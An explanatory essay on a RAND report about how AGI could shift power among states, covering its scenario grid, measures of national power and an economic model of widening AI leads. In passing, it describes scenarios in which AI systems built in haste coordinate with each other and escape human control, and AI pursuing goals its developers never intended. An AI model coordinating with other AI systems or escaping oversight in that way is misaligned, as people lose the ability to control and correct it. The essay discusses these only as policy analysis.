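# Four geopolitical end states of transformative AI: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or development is halted

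## Where the four outcomes come from

The four outcomes come from *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a paper written for RAND, an American nonprofit that researches public policy. The paper examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to perform any intellectual task that humans can, would change the balance of power between states, above all between the United States and China. It also uses the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system that far outperforms humans in every field. It describes four end states, meaning long-run distributions of power after someone has built AGI or everyone has stopped trying: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or development stops before AGI exists.

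New technology has shifted power between states before. Pavel and colleagues mention the caravel, the ship Europeans used to build overseas empires, and the oil trade, which reshaped alliances. AGI would presumably have broader effects than either, because it could do any intellectual task, including scientific research, writing software and helping plan a military campaign, and its owner could run many copies at once.

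The United States and China dominate the discussion because they lead the field. Training and running the most advanced systems takes data, electricity, skilled people and computing power, which comes chiefly from advanced chips. The experts whom Pavel and colleagues interviewed generally agreed that the United States led as of 2025, and virtually all of them put China second, citing its many AI developers, large technology companies and state support. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Taiwan, which Beijing claims, makes most of the world's advanced chips, so the contest over AI is tied to one of the world's most dangerous territorial disputes.

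People disagree about what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that at least matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10 percent, using tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), scored 27 percent and 57 percent, and both scored zero on long-term memory storage. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought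 so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

Pavel and colleagues avoid this dispute, saying in a footnote that they care about what very capable AI would do to geopolitics, not where the line for AGI falls. This seems right for their purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score measures human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and does not directly predict automation. A system could score 100 percent and barely change the balance of power if it cost too much to run or if its home country was slow to use it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly concludes that a country that built AGI would still have to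 turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment fails badly enough, the country that built the system and its rival might both fail to benefit from it. This possibility is much of the reason for having more than two outcomes.

### The 2023 paper and the interviews

*How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner of the 2025 report and also written for RAND, laid out four scenarios based on who controls the development of AI. In the first, American companies lead and the government hardly intervenes. In another, the US government takes control of the technology, perhaps with close allies. In "Chinese Surprise", three Chinese organizations announce a breakthrough that nobody abroad expected. In the last, an international consortium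 of governments, companies and universities develops AI together. The scenarios mostly describe who is in charge and say less about who ends up stronger. The paper also suggested that AI might become a geopolitical actor in its own right, with motives unlike those of governments or companies, and the 2025 report includes this idea as one way every state could lose power.

Two judgments changed between the 2023 paper and the 2025 report. In 2023, the experts consulted thought China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI, though it might do better than the United States at putting existing technology to use. By 2025, the interviewees credited China with significant capabilities of its own. The 2023 paper also held that AI lacks obvious inputs for a government to regulate, since data and computing power are widely available. The 2025 report treats chips as an input that governments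 can regulate, and export controls as a way to influence how many actors can build AGI. This second change matters because if no government could restrict the inputs, governments could not control the number of AGI developers, and sorting futures by that number would be of little use to policymakers.

Pavel and colleagues began the 2025 study with a literature review. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "geopolitics and AI" and "AI forecasting", judged the field highly undertheorized, and so added statements from industry, independent journalists and technologists. They then drafted scenarios and took them to 26 leading AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. They promised the interviewees confidentiality and held semistructured interviews, which follow a prepared script but allow digressions. After the interviews and some further reading, they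 revised the scenarios into the eight they published.

The interview script is in an appendix. Interviewers first asked whether humanity was on a path to AGI. They then presented the draft futures and asked which was most likely, which was most preferable and what was missing. Next, they asked what would happen if private companies led while the US government struggled to understand or influence the work, and what would happen if the government took over, for instance by nationalizing the compute needed for training. These two hypotheticals are nearly identical to the first two scenarios from 2023. Pavel and colleagues do not publish a tally of the answers, so readers cannot tell how many of the 26 interviewees thought any given future was likely.

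One of the two RAND traditions behind the method is assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US military. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes a procedure that starts from an existing plan, identifies the assumptions that the plan most depends on and that could plausibly fail, and builds scenarios in which one of them does. It also produces signposts, observable events that show an assumption is failing. Pavel and colleagues say only that they "drew inspiration" from assumption-based planning, which is accurate because they had no plan to test. They wrote each future first and then listed what would have to be true for it to come about, which is closer to running the procedure in reverse. The list of assumptions for each scenario is useful because readers can check it against events.

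The other tradition is decisionmaking under deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system relate to each other, how probable different values of its key parameters are, or how to weigh the possible outcomes. AGI arguably meets all three conditions. Specialists disagree about how AI capability turns into national power, they give widely different odds, and some would see a treaty that stopped AGI as a rescue while others would see it as a disaster. The usual advice in such cases is to look for plans that work tolerably well across many futures instead of the best plan for the most likely one.

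In its full form, this is a computational exercise. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND tested a Californian water agency's long-range plan against 200 combinations of assumptions about climate, costs and the agency's own performance. The plan exceeded its cost target in about 120 of them, and the analysts traced the failures to three conditions occurring together: less rain, less of it reaching the aquifers, and a larger climate effect on imported water. The technique is called Robust Decision Making. Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) explains that assumption-based planning is one of its components, so the two traditions behind the AGI report are closely related.

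Pavel and colleagues ran no model, and it is hard to see what model they could have run. They took from the tradition a reason to study unlikely futures, because even a small chance of a catastrophe can justify a policy response. But they could not adopt its safeguard against arbitrary choice. Lempert and colleagues warn that a small number of scenarios used to represent many futures can "appear arbitrary or biased", and the eight scenarios that seven authors settled on after 26 conversations are open to that criticism.

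### From governance to national power

The interviewees saw scenarios about whether humans would manage to govern AGI, not about national power. Pavel and colleagues refer to four scenarios, but the interview script lists five, and the names and descriptions vary a little between the two appendices. In the script, governance succeeds in two scenarios. In the New Renaissance, AGI development goes ahead under controls and drives an age of discovery. In the Corked Bottle, fear of the risks stops development. Governance fails in the other three: AGI escapes any feasible control and the role of humans becomes uncertain; one country or alliance seizes the technology and leaves the rest behind; or nonstate actors use it to create a "neomedieval" world of weak states and fragmented societies.

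The final report does not trace step by step how this list became the published one, but the two lists match fairly well. The Corked Bottle kept its name and became one form of the halt. The future in which one country or alliance predominates was split in two, depending on whether that country is the United States or an adversary. Runaway AGI and neomedieval anarchy, which were separate failures in the script, were merged into one end state because the United States and its rivals lose power in both. Only the New Renaissance has no counterpart. The final report treats good governance as an assumption within particular scenarios and no longer as an outcome.

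The change has a real drawback, because a world in which AGI goes well for nearly everyone no longer has its own column. But it also helps defense planners, who can at least begin to ask what would raise or lower a country's power. They could learn very little from "governance wins" about where their own country would stand.

The interviewees were generally averse to sorting outcomes by whether the United States wins or loses. They described more complicated outcomes and stressed that AGI might transform societies and international politics with heavily mixed effects. Their other answers, as Pavel and colleagues summarize them, help explain why. Virtually all of them doubted that society could absorb even an aligned AGI without large-scale disruption. Some worried that power would gather in a few companies, others that humans would lose control altogether. On these views, a country could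 build AGI first and still end up weaker, an outcome that neither "winning" nor "losing" describes.

The four end states that resulted have these definitions:

1. The United States gains power. AGI particularly benefits the United States as a geopolitical actor, so that its national power rises in relative terms from where it stood before AGI. The authors' label adds that this is a gain "vis-à-vis the world".
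2. An adversary gains power. AGI particularly benefits one or more US adversaries, whose national power rises in relative terms from where it stood before. The label makes this a gain over the United States.
3. Both lose power. The geopolitical power of the United States and that of its adversaries fall in relative terms from their earlier levels.
4. Development stops. Work on AGI ends before AGI exists, and AGI therefore has no effect on geopolitics.

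The first three outcomes are defined by comparing an actor's power with its own past power, but the labels of the first two also suggest a comparison with other actors, so it is somewhat unclear which comparison is meant. The fourth describes what happens to the technology and leaves open who holds power afterwards. Pavel and colleagues also mention a possible fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power relative to the rest of the world, but they include it in the first two because such a gain tends to favor one side.

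### Centralized and decentralized development

Interviewees regularly said that the number of actors able to develop AGI is important to which end state comes about. Pavel and colleagues made this their second axis. It runs from centralized, where a single actor or small coalition leads, to decentralized, where several actors develop AGI or the ability to do so spreads widely. Many of the experts thought that a world with few AGI systems would be easier to govern, and that having many would put the technology into untrustworthy hands.

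Cost is the most obvious limit on who can develop AGI. As long as it demands enormous amounts of compute, only rich states and large companies can attempt it, though an unexpected technical breakthrough could cut the requirement sharply and let many others in. Governments can also keep the field small with export controls on advanced chips or rules about who may develop AI, and without these it tends to grow. Theft and open publication enlarge the field too, because training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how a system behaves, and anyone can copy them once the owner releases or loses them. Sharing research concentrates development when countries pool their work in a formal coalition, but disperses it when researchers publish openly.

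Crossing this axis with the four end states gives eight scenarios.

| End state | Several actors race to develop AGI (decentralized) | One actor leads (centralized) |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads: many countries develop AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and restrict rivals' access to chips | The New '90s: the US government and American companies build AGI together and stay more than a year ahead |
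| An adversary gains power | Cold War 2: China and the United States reach roughly equal AGI, which ends the clear American advantage | Authoritarian Advantage: AGI suits centralized rule, and China gains influence abroad while the United States struggles with unrest at home |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier: AGI becomes cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and radicals faster than states can respond | The AGI Coup: AGI systems that a few companies built in haste coordinate and escape human control |
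| Development stops | The Corked Bottle: a serious AI accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, which both powers quietly skirt | Mushroom Cloud Computing: China fears falling behind for good and takes drastic action that could lead to war |

"Decentralized" in this scheme means roughly that no single side dominates, whether or not AGI is widely available. Cold War 2 counts as decentralized although it has only two leading developers, and Pavel and colleagues assume there that AGI stays so expensive that only large firms and states can afford it. The Wild Frontier is also decentralized, but there they assume that AGI is cheap and easy. The AGI Coup counts as centralized even though it has "a few well-resourced companies" in the field.

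### What the authors do not claim

Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios to explore extreme outcomes, including tail risks, which are events of low probability and very large effect. They state that the scenarios are not predictions. They defend this choice by quoting the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed, writing about Pearl Harbor, that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". His point is fair, but because the scenarios were chosen this way, the even spacing of the grid doesn't imply that each cell has roughly a one-in-eight chance, or any particular chance. The grid omits a moderate outcome, in which AGI arrives slowly and national power shifts by a few points, because Pavel and colleagues were looking for extremes.

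The authors acknowledge that their selection of experts introduces a bias. They sought people who had written on geopolitics, technology and AI together, but interviewed mainly AI experts. The scenarios may therefore give too much weight to technical matters, such as the cost of training or the difficulty of alignment, and too little to what a diplomat or an economic historian would have raised. The authors used the interviews to select and design the scenarios as well as to test them, so any blind spot the interviewees shared probably carried over into the grid.

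Pavel and colleagues do not claim that their eight scenarios are complete. The scenarios are the ones that interviewees paid most attention to, and they call the halts in particular "inexhaustive counterfactuals". They also assume, without arguing for it, that AGI is possible and will be transformative. If either assumption is wrong, most of the grid no longer applies.

The two axes are linked, which makes it harder to read the grid as cause and effect. The number of developers helps determine who gains power, but governments already competing for power also influence the number of developers, for example when the United States limits chip exports because it fears China. A technical change can move both axes at once. If training becomes much cheaper, more actors can build AGI, no single country can easily dominate, and American export controls lose much of their force.

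## What counts as a gain or loss of national power

Pavel and colleagues define the first three end states by relative power, but leave open whether to compare a country with its own past, its rival or the whole world. A country can gain power by one of these comparisons and lose it by another.

### Two invented worlds

Suppose national power could be measured in units. Before AGI, the United States has 30 units, China has 20, and all other countries together have 50.

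In a "catch-up" world, AGI raises American power from 30 units to 60 and Chinese power from 20 to 50, while the others stay at 50. The world total grows from 100 to 160, so the American share rises from 30 percent to 37.5 percent, which fits the end state in which the United States gains power "vis-à-vis the world". But the United States goes from having 1.5 times as much power as China to having 1.2 times as much. Because China has gained power both in absolute terms and relative to the United States, the same world also fits the end state in which an adversary gains power.

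In a "rise of the rest" world, the United States stays at 30 units of resources and China at 20, while everyone else goes from 50 to 150. The American and Chinese shares of the total both halve. This is the end state in which both lose power if power is measured by share, but neither country's power has changed if it is measured against that country's own past.

| Comparison | Catch-up | Rise of the rest |
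|---|---|---|
| American power against its earlier level | 30 to 60 (up) | 30 to 30 (no change) |
| American power as a multiple of China's | 1.5 to 1.2 (down) | 1.5 to 1.5 (no change) |
| American share of the world total | 30% to 37.5% (up) | 30% to 15% (down) |
| Chinese share of the world total | 20% to 31.25% (up) | 20% to 10% (down) |

Some mixing of baselines is unavoidable. Two rivals can't both lose power relative to each other, so an end state in which both lose needs an outside comparison. But the first two end states overlap because, under their labels, American gains are measured against the world and an adversary's gains against the United States. Using the same measure for both removes the overlap. Catch-up counts as a Chinese gain if the measure is the ratio of the two countries' power, and as a gain for both if it is each country's share of world power. Pavel and colleagues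 mention the outcome in which both gain but do not list it separately.

Placements in the grid seem to be based on the ratio of American power to the adversary's. Cold War 2 is in the adversary's column because the United States no longer has a clear lead, even though its share of world power could easily have risen.

Shares of power always add up to 100 percent, so if the United States and China both lose share, some other actor must gain it. Anyone who forecasts this outcome should be able to name that actor. In the rise of the rest, other countries gain the share. In Pavel and colleagues' scenarios, it goes to a broad mix of state and nonstate actors (the Wild Frontier) or to a coalition of AGI systems (the AGI Coup). Every country can lose power, however, when power is compared with the past. If an accident destroyed half of every country's resources, all of them would be weaker than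 before, but their shares would be unchanged. The definition of "both lose power" also covers that case.

### The world in which AGI never came

Pavel and colleagues define the first two end states as ones in which AGI "particularly benefits" the side that gains. This is a causal claim, so a country's power should be compared with what it would have been in the same year without AGI. Comparing its power before and after AGI can't settle the claim, because countries rise and decline for many other reasons.

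This baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that in the catch-up world, ordinary economic growth without AGI would have brought the United States and China to 40 units each, with the others at 50. With AGI, the United States has 1.2 times as much power as China. The American lead has shrunk since the years before AGI, but AGI has still helped the United States, because the lead would otherwise have vanished. China's share of the world total is about 31 percent either way.

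An analyst who uses a world without AGI as the baseline has to forecast ordinary growth as well as the effects of AGI, because nobody can observe that world, and people will dispute both forecasts. It still seems the right baseline for most policy questions, because a government deciding whether to speed up or slow down AI development is choosing between two futures and cannot choose to keep the 2025 balance of power.

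### Absolute and relative gains

A state makes an absolute gain when it improves on its earlier position, and a relative gain when it gains more than the other side. *Relative gains*, part of an Open University course on China and the United States, explains that states concerned with relative gains will often give up large absolute ones, and may set aside gains in trade because they worry about security. American limits on chip sales to China fit this description, since American firms lose customers so that China will have less computing power.

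Even with this distinction, which country gains more can depend on how gains are measured. In the catch-up world, each country gains 30 units, so the gap between them is still 10, but China gains more in percentage terms, 150 percent against 100 percent for the United States.

Scholars known as realists think that states care mainly about relative gains. They hold that states must look after their own security because no higher authority will do it for them. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, wrote in 1979 that even large absolute gains for both sides will not lead to cooperation "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities" (quoted by the Open University).

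Liberals, the realists' opponents in this debate, reply that cooperation brings gains over time. They often illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist, gives a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 10. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But over three rounds, two players who always cooperate lose only 3 each, compared with 15 each if they always defect.

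The essay objects that this argument assumes there will be another round. If one side can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. This objection clearly applies to AGI. A government that expects AI to bring moderate advantages can accept a deal that helps its rival a little more, since it can bargain again later, but it can't count on a later round if it expects its rival to gain the means to disable its armed forces.

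Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) used a simple game-theoretic model to recast the debate, which scholars had usually traced to different assumptions about what states want. According to the essay's summary of his 1994 article, how much a state cares about relative gains depends on its security environment, including whether attack is easier than defense. Two of Pavel and colleagues' scenarios differ in the balance between attack and defense. In the New '90s, AI is much better at finding weaknesses in computer security than at fixing them, while in the Multilateral Coalition of Democracies it favors neither attack nor defense. On Powell's view, a small Chinese gain on the United States would worry Washington far more in the New '90s than in the Multilateral Coalition.

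The number of serious competitors also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors but matters much less when there are more than two. Intuitively, a country that refuses a profitable deal with one rival falls behind all the others that keep making deals. Grieco, a realist, objected in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. If Snidal is right, the best baseline depends on how many powers count. If only the United States and China dominate, leaders will watch the ratio of their power, and Chinese catch-up will look like an American defeat. If Europe, India and others are also strong, the American share of total power is more informative.

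A relative loss of power is not necessarily bad for the people who live through it. In the "rise of the rest" scenario, Americans are no poorer than before, and they might benefit from medicines and inventions that a richer world produces.

### Resources and influence

So far the units have stood for resources, such as money, weapons and computing power. But power can also mean influence, or how often a country gets its way. Pavel and colleagues use both senses. Cold War 2 is mostly about resources, because the two economies and militaries are roughly equal. Authoritarian Advantage is largely about influence, as China wins partners in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East while American alliances weaken. In the New '90s, American influence comes partly from deciding who else may use the best AGI.

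Having more resources does not always give a state more influence. The Open University points out that a state may fear lopsided dependence on another state, which could threaten to exploit that dependence. It also says that China and the United States have both long had this worry about oil. A country could have more of almost everything than its supplier and still have to give way to it. Chips could create the same kind of dependence.

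Influence is also harder than wealth to expand for everyone at once, because two countries can't both control the same territory. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* goes further, arguing that when states bargain over something worth fighting for, they are dividing a fixed good, so one side's gain is always the other's loss. The essay's example is a 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the existing border. India gave up no land it held, but the essay counts the agreement as a relative loss for India because India wanted more than it got. It treats any goodwill that followed as a separate benefit.

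This describes borders well but economic output poorly, since AGI might increase output for both sides. It also adds another baseline, what a country hoped for. That may matter in practice, because if American leaders expect AGI to restore the dominance of the 1990s, they could see anything less as a loss.

### How scholars measure power

Most measures of power count resources because influence is hard to count. A widely used one is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2022. The index combines six indicators: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. A state's score is the average of its shares of the total for all states on each indicator.

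CINC would reflect some effects of AGI, because data centers use a great deal of electricity and robot factories might produce more steel. But three of the six indicators are counts of people. If a country had 20 percent of the world total on every indicator and then doubled its share of energy consumption to 40 percent by running millions of AI workers, its score would rise only to 23.3 percent. If it then replaced half its soldiers with drones, its score would fall, even if its army became far more dangerous. A single data error can also distort the index. Correlates of War reports that correcting a typo in Russia's military personnel for 2000 cut the country's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

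A more serious problem for this subject is that CINC includes only states. Their shares add up to 100 percent whatever happens outside governments, so the index can't show all states losing power to companies, criminals or AI systems, and it might barely change in the AGI Coup.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year, counts output whether people or machines produce it, so it would capture much of an AI boom. But it would miss cheap developments that matter a lot to national power. If AGI found a flaw in a rival's missile defenses using a few dollars' worth of computing, the military balance might change a great deal with almost no change in GDP. GDP also counts production where it takes place. An American company's data center in a Persian Gulf country adds to that country's GDP, although the US government may have more say over who uses it.

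In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Beckley argued that GDP and population are misleading measures of power because they are gross figures. He proposed measuring net resources, a country's assets minus its liabilities, and held that this reveals weaknesses in countries such as China. His rough measure is GDP multiplied by GDP per head, which favors rich countries over merely large ones because a large population uses up much of what it produces.

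If the units of the catch-up world are GDP and China has four times as many people as the United States, which is close to the real proportion, then on Beckley's measure the United States starts with 9 times China's power and ends with 5.76 times. On GDP alone, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Both measures show China catching up, but an analyst using GDP would conclude that the countries were nearly equal, while one using Beckley's measure would still see American dominance.

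Beckley's measure would become harder to interpret if machines did most of the work. GDP per head is a reasonable sign of a country's efficiency today because people do most of the work, but in an automated economy it would mainly reflect the number of machines per resident. If two countries had the same GDP but one had a hundredth of the other's population, the smaller country would score 100 times as high, so a tiny state full of foreign-owned data centers could appear to be a superpower.

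None of the three measures covers what AGI would change most directly. An analyst would want to add at least the computing power a country controls and how well its government and army can use it, though there is no agreed way to weigh these against steel production or troop numbers.

### Who is "the United States"?

Whether a country gains or loses power also depends on whose power counts. "The United States" could mean the country as a whole, its government, its companies or its citizens, and AGI might affect each very differently.

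Whether the United States gains power can depend on whether the name refers to the country or to its government. In the catch-up world, where the United States goes from 30 units to 60, the government might control 20 of the original 30 units and American companies the other 10. If the companies control 45 units after AGI and the government 15, the country has doubled its power and raised its share of the world total. But the government has lost a quarter of its power, and its share has dropped from 20 percent to about 9 percent.

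Pavel and colleagues treat companies inconsistently. In the Multilateral Coalition of Democracies, productivity gains at American technology firms are part of American strength. In the Wild Frontier, corporations are among the nonstate actors whose new capabilities strain governments, so their rise counts toward the decline of states. An American company with its own AGI could therefore count toward either American strength or the decline of the state. The New '90s scenario avoids this ambiguity by assuming that policymakers find arrangements that keep the government from being weakened and that AGI does not undermine the state's legitimacy.

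Pavel and colleagues took the possible conflict more seriously in the report's 2023 forerunner. They wrote that countries and corporations have long competed for power, and that large technology companies now influence national economies and local politics in new ways. In their scenarios of company leadership and government takeover, the country could have the same total resources but very different people in charge of them.

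The 2025 definition refers to benefits to the United States "as a geopolitical actor", which most naturally means the state acting abroad through its government. On that reading, a company's gains count as American power only to the extent that Washington can tax them, direct them or rely on the company's cooperation. This rule is sensible for defense planners, but it doesn't account for how citizens fare. If machines replaced most workers and the profits went to a few owners and the Treasury, the government could become much stronger abroad while most Americans became poorer, and the outcome would still count as a gain for the United States in the grid.

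## When a lead in AI becomes a lasting lead in power

The first two end states require that a country ahead in AI can turn its lead into power and that its rivals can't soon undo the advantage. Either condition can fail without the other. A country might use its AI well for a year and then find that its rivals have the same systems, or it might keep the best AI for a decade and gain little power from it.

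### Five mechanisms

Jacob Stokes, who wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS, proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China:

1. It could speed up economic growth and expand what a country can produce.
2. It could help one country consolidate influence over the information that people around the world see.
3. It could provide new military capabilities.
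4. It could pursue goals its developers never intended, on a large scale, or escape human control.
5. It could have political effects further downstream, for example by weakening social cohesion.

Economic growth, influence over information and military capability would mostly help the country that is ahead in AI. Losing control of AI systems might harm that country first, because it would be running the most capable ones. Politically, its government might use new wealth to win support or might face unrest as machines replaced workers. The country could therefore lose power even if no rival ever caught up with it in AI.

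Stokes argues that a country might build AGI and still fail to turn it into power, because the system would have to do specific valuable tasks more cost-effectively than the alternatives. An AGI might quickly design a better warship, but the navy would still need steel, a shipyard and several years to build it. Where ordinary software or cheap labor already does a job well, AGI would add little.

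Stokes also divides the contest into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. The phases might blur together, because AGI may not arrive at a single observable moment. A lead could produce lasting power if only one country had AGI for a long time, or if it had AGI alone only briefly but gained advantages that lasted after its rival caught up. An economic model published in 2026 describes how such advantages might last.

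### The gaps between leader and follower

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, defines a first-mover advantage as a temporary lead in AI capability, deployment or infrastructure. This lead becomes a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening it until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter.

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

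- x, technology quality: how productive each side's technology makes a unit of labor, whether human or AI
- z, deployment: how much labor each side gets from the AI it has put to work
- h, hardware: the chips, data centers and electricity each side has for running AI
- k, capital: each side's other machinery, buildings and equipment per person

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. Zero means that the two sides are equal, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower, and adding two gaps amounts to multiplying two ratios. The gap in income per person, y, is:

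y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z)

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose the leader's technology is 1.2 times as good as the follower's and its deployed AI gives it 1.5 times as much labor per person. Together these make the leader 1.8 times as productive. If both sides start with the same capital, the leader's income is only about 1.5 times the follower's, because its more productive workers still have the same machines. As investment raises the leader's capital in proportion, its income rises to 1.8 times the follower's.

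Sytsma considers two speeds for this response. With fast capital, k immediately equals x + z, and so does y. With slow capital, k moves a fraction of the way toward y each year, which gives the follower some time to catch up technologically before the leader's full income advantage appears.

### How the gaps feed each other

The leader begins with a head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, three equations govern what happens:

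yearly change in x = βz − ax

yearly change in z = ρx − bz − τ(z − h)

yearly change in h = μy − ch

The letters a, b and c are the rates at which each gap closes without feedback, as the follower copies the leader's technology, adopts AI and builds data centers. (Sytsma writes them as negative numbers, with the symbol λ.) The other letters describe feedback. β measures how much the data and experience a country gains from wider AI use improve its technology. Better technology encourages more deployment, at a rate of ρ, and higher income pays for more hardware, at a rate of μ.

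The term with τ applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. The leader then wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, so its deployment slows. In that case h also replaces z in the first equation, since a country learns nothing from AI it lacks the chips to run.

### When a lead fades

The simplest case is one in which both sides have plenty of hardware and capital adjusts quickly. Only x and z then matter, and the lead fades if:

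a × b > β × ρ

A lead fades if the product of the two decay rates, ab, is greater than the product of the two feedbacks, βρ. A technology gap of x can sustain a deployment gap of ρx/b, and a deployment gap of z can sustain a technology gap of βz/a. Each pass through this loop therefore multiplies the gap by βρ/ab, so the gap shrinks if this number is less than 1 and grows if it is more than 1.

Sytsma gives four sets of illustrative values. In the "scaling wall", AI progress runs into limits, gaps close quickly and feedback is weak. Both decay rates are 0.25 (product 0.0625) and the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1 (product 0.005), so one trip around the loop leaves 8 percent of the original gap and the lead disappears. In the "development flywheel", both decay rates are 0.2 (product 0.04) and both feedbacks are 0.9 (product 0.81), so one trip multiplies the gap by about 20.

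At the flywheel values, with unlimited hardware, the logarithmic gap doubles about once a year, so the income ratio is squared in that time. A leader with 1.1 times the follower's income would have about 1.2 times as much after one year, 1.5 times after two and 21 times after five. This example doesn't assume that AI improves itself. The follower copies the leader's technology fast enough that copying alone would halve the gap every three and a half years, but the leader learns faster from its own use of AI.

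A self-improving AI corresponds to a negative value of a. An existing technology gap then widens further, because the leader uses its better AI to do better AI research. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. This case always fails the test because b is positive in every run, so a × b is negative, while β × ρ can't fall below zero. Appendix A of the report also requires a + b to be positive, and strong self-improvement in technology violates that condition.

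Scarce hardware changes the calculation. Appendix A gives three conditions for the lead to fade when hardware limits deployment and capital adjusts quickly. One is that b + τ be positive, which is always true for the values that Sytsma considers. Another is that a + c exceed μ. The condition that usually decides the outcome is:

a × (c − μ) > β × μ

In this loop, the leader now earns more, buys more hardware, uses more AI, learns from that use and earns more again. Applying both tests to the illustrative values gives the following results.

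| Illustrative case | a × b against β × ρ | Plentiful hardware | a × (c − μ) against β × μ | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 against 0.005 | Lead fades | 0.06 against 0.0005 | Lead fades |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 against 0.08 | Lead grows | 0.015 against 0.01 | Lead fades slowly |
| Development flywheel | 0.04 against 0.81 | Lead grows | 0.02 against 0.09 | Lead grows |
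| Intelligence explosion | −0.01 against 0.01 | Lead grows | 0.005 against 0.015 | Lead grows |

In the "stable gap" case, the same leader would pull away with unlimited hardware, and its lead shrinks only because its hardware is limited. The gap takes about 30 years to halve, so it looks permanent in Sytsma's 20-year chart. Scarce hardware also slows the flywheel but doesn't stop it, so the logarithmic gap takes four or five years to double instead of one. By then, the leader's hardware protects its lead, because the poorer follower can't afford to match it.

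Appendix A shows that when hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but can't turn a growing lead into a fading one. When hardware is scarce, the condition a × (c − μ) > β × μ still has to hold, along with some further requirements.

### The simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values, simulating 20 years each time. The runs covered four lengths of head start (3, 6, 12 and 24 months) and both speeds of capital adjustment, with 500 runs for each combination. Some ranges have an empirical basis, such as the range for b, which comes from the spread of smartphones. There was no evidence for β or ρ, so Sytsma let each vary from 0 to 1.

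The lead kept growing in about 79 percent of the runs and faded in about 21 percent. The length of the head start hardly affected these shares, but it had a much larger effect on the size of the eventual gap. Sytsma found that the leader ended up at least 100 times as rich per person as the follower in 39 percent of runs with a 3-month head start and slow capital, and in 62 percent of runs with a 24-month head start and fast capital.

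The 79 percent depends largely on the range chosen for a, which runs from −0.5 to 0.3, so it shouldn't be read as a probability, and Sytsma doesn't present it as one. Because the draws were uniform, about five-eighths of them had self-improving AI, and all of those were bound to diverge. A range that started at zero would have excluded them. Among the draws without self-improvement, a little under half seem to have diverged, which is better evidence that the other feedbacks matter. But the ranges favor divergence there too, because a × b can be at most 0.108, while β × ρ averages 0.25.

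The −0.5 limit is also flawed because it treats a speed as a feedback parameter. Sytsma derived it from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much faster software would improve if AI did the research. If the leader's software improved four times as fast as before, half of that progress counted toward technology quality, and a quarter of the extra speed stayed with the leader, the gap would widen by about 0.53 a year. But the parameter a measures how much faster the gap widens as it gets larger. If the leader gained a constant 0.53 a year and the follower copied a fixed fraction of the gap, the gap would eventually level off, whereas using 0.53 as feedback makes it accelerate without limit.

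A lead can widen without self-improving AI, but in this model it rarely becomes enormous within two decades. Of the 2,024 runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich, 1,942 had self-improving AI. In nearly all of the other 82, the leader reinvested its income in hardware. Only two came from the feedback loop between deployment and learning alone, because a country whose deployment is growing that fast soon runs short of chips. In runs where the lead kept growing but didn't reach 100-fold, the leader was on average 1.3 times as rich after 20 years.

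### Intervening early or late

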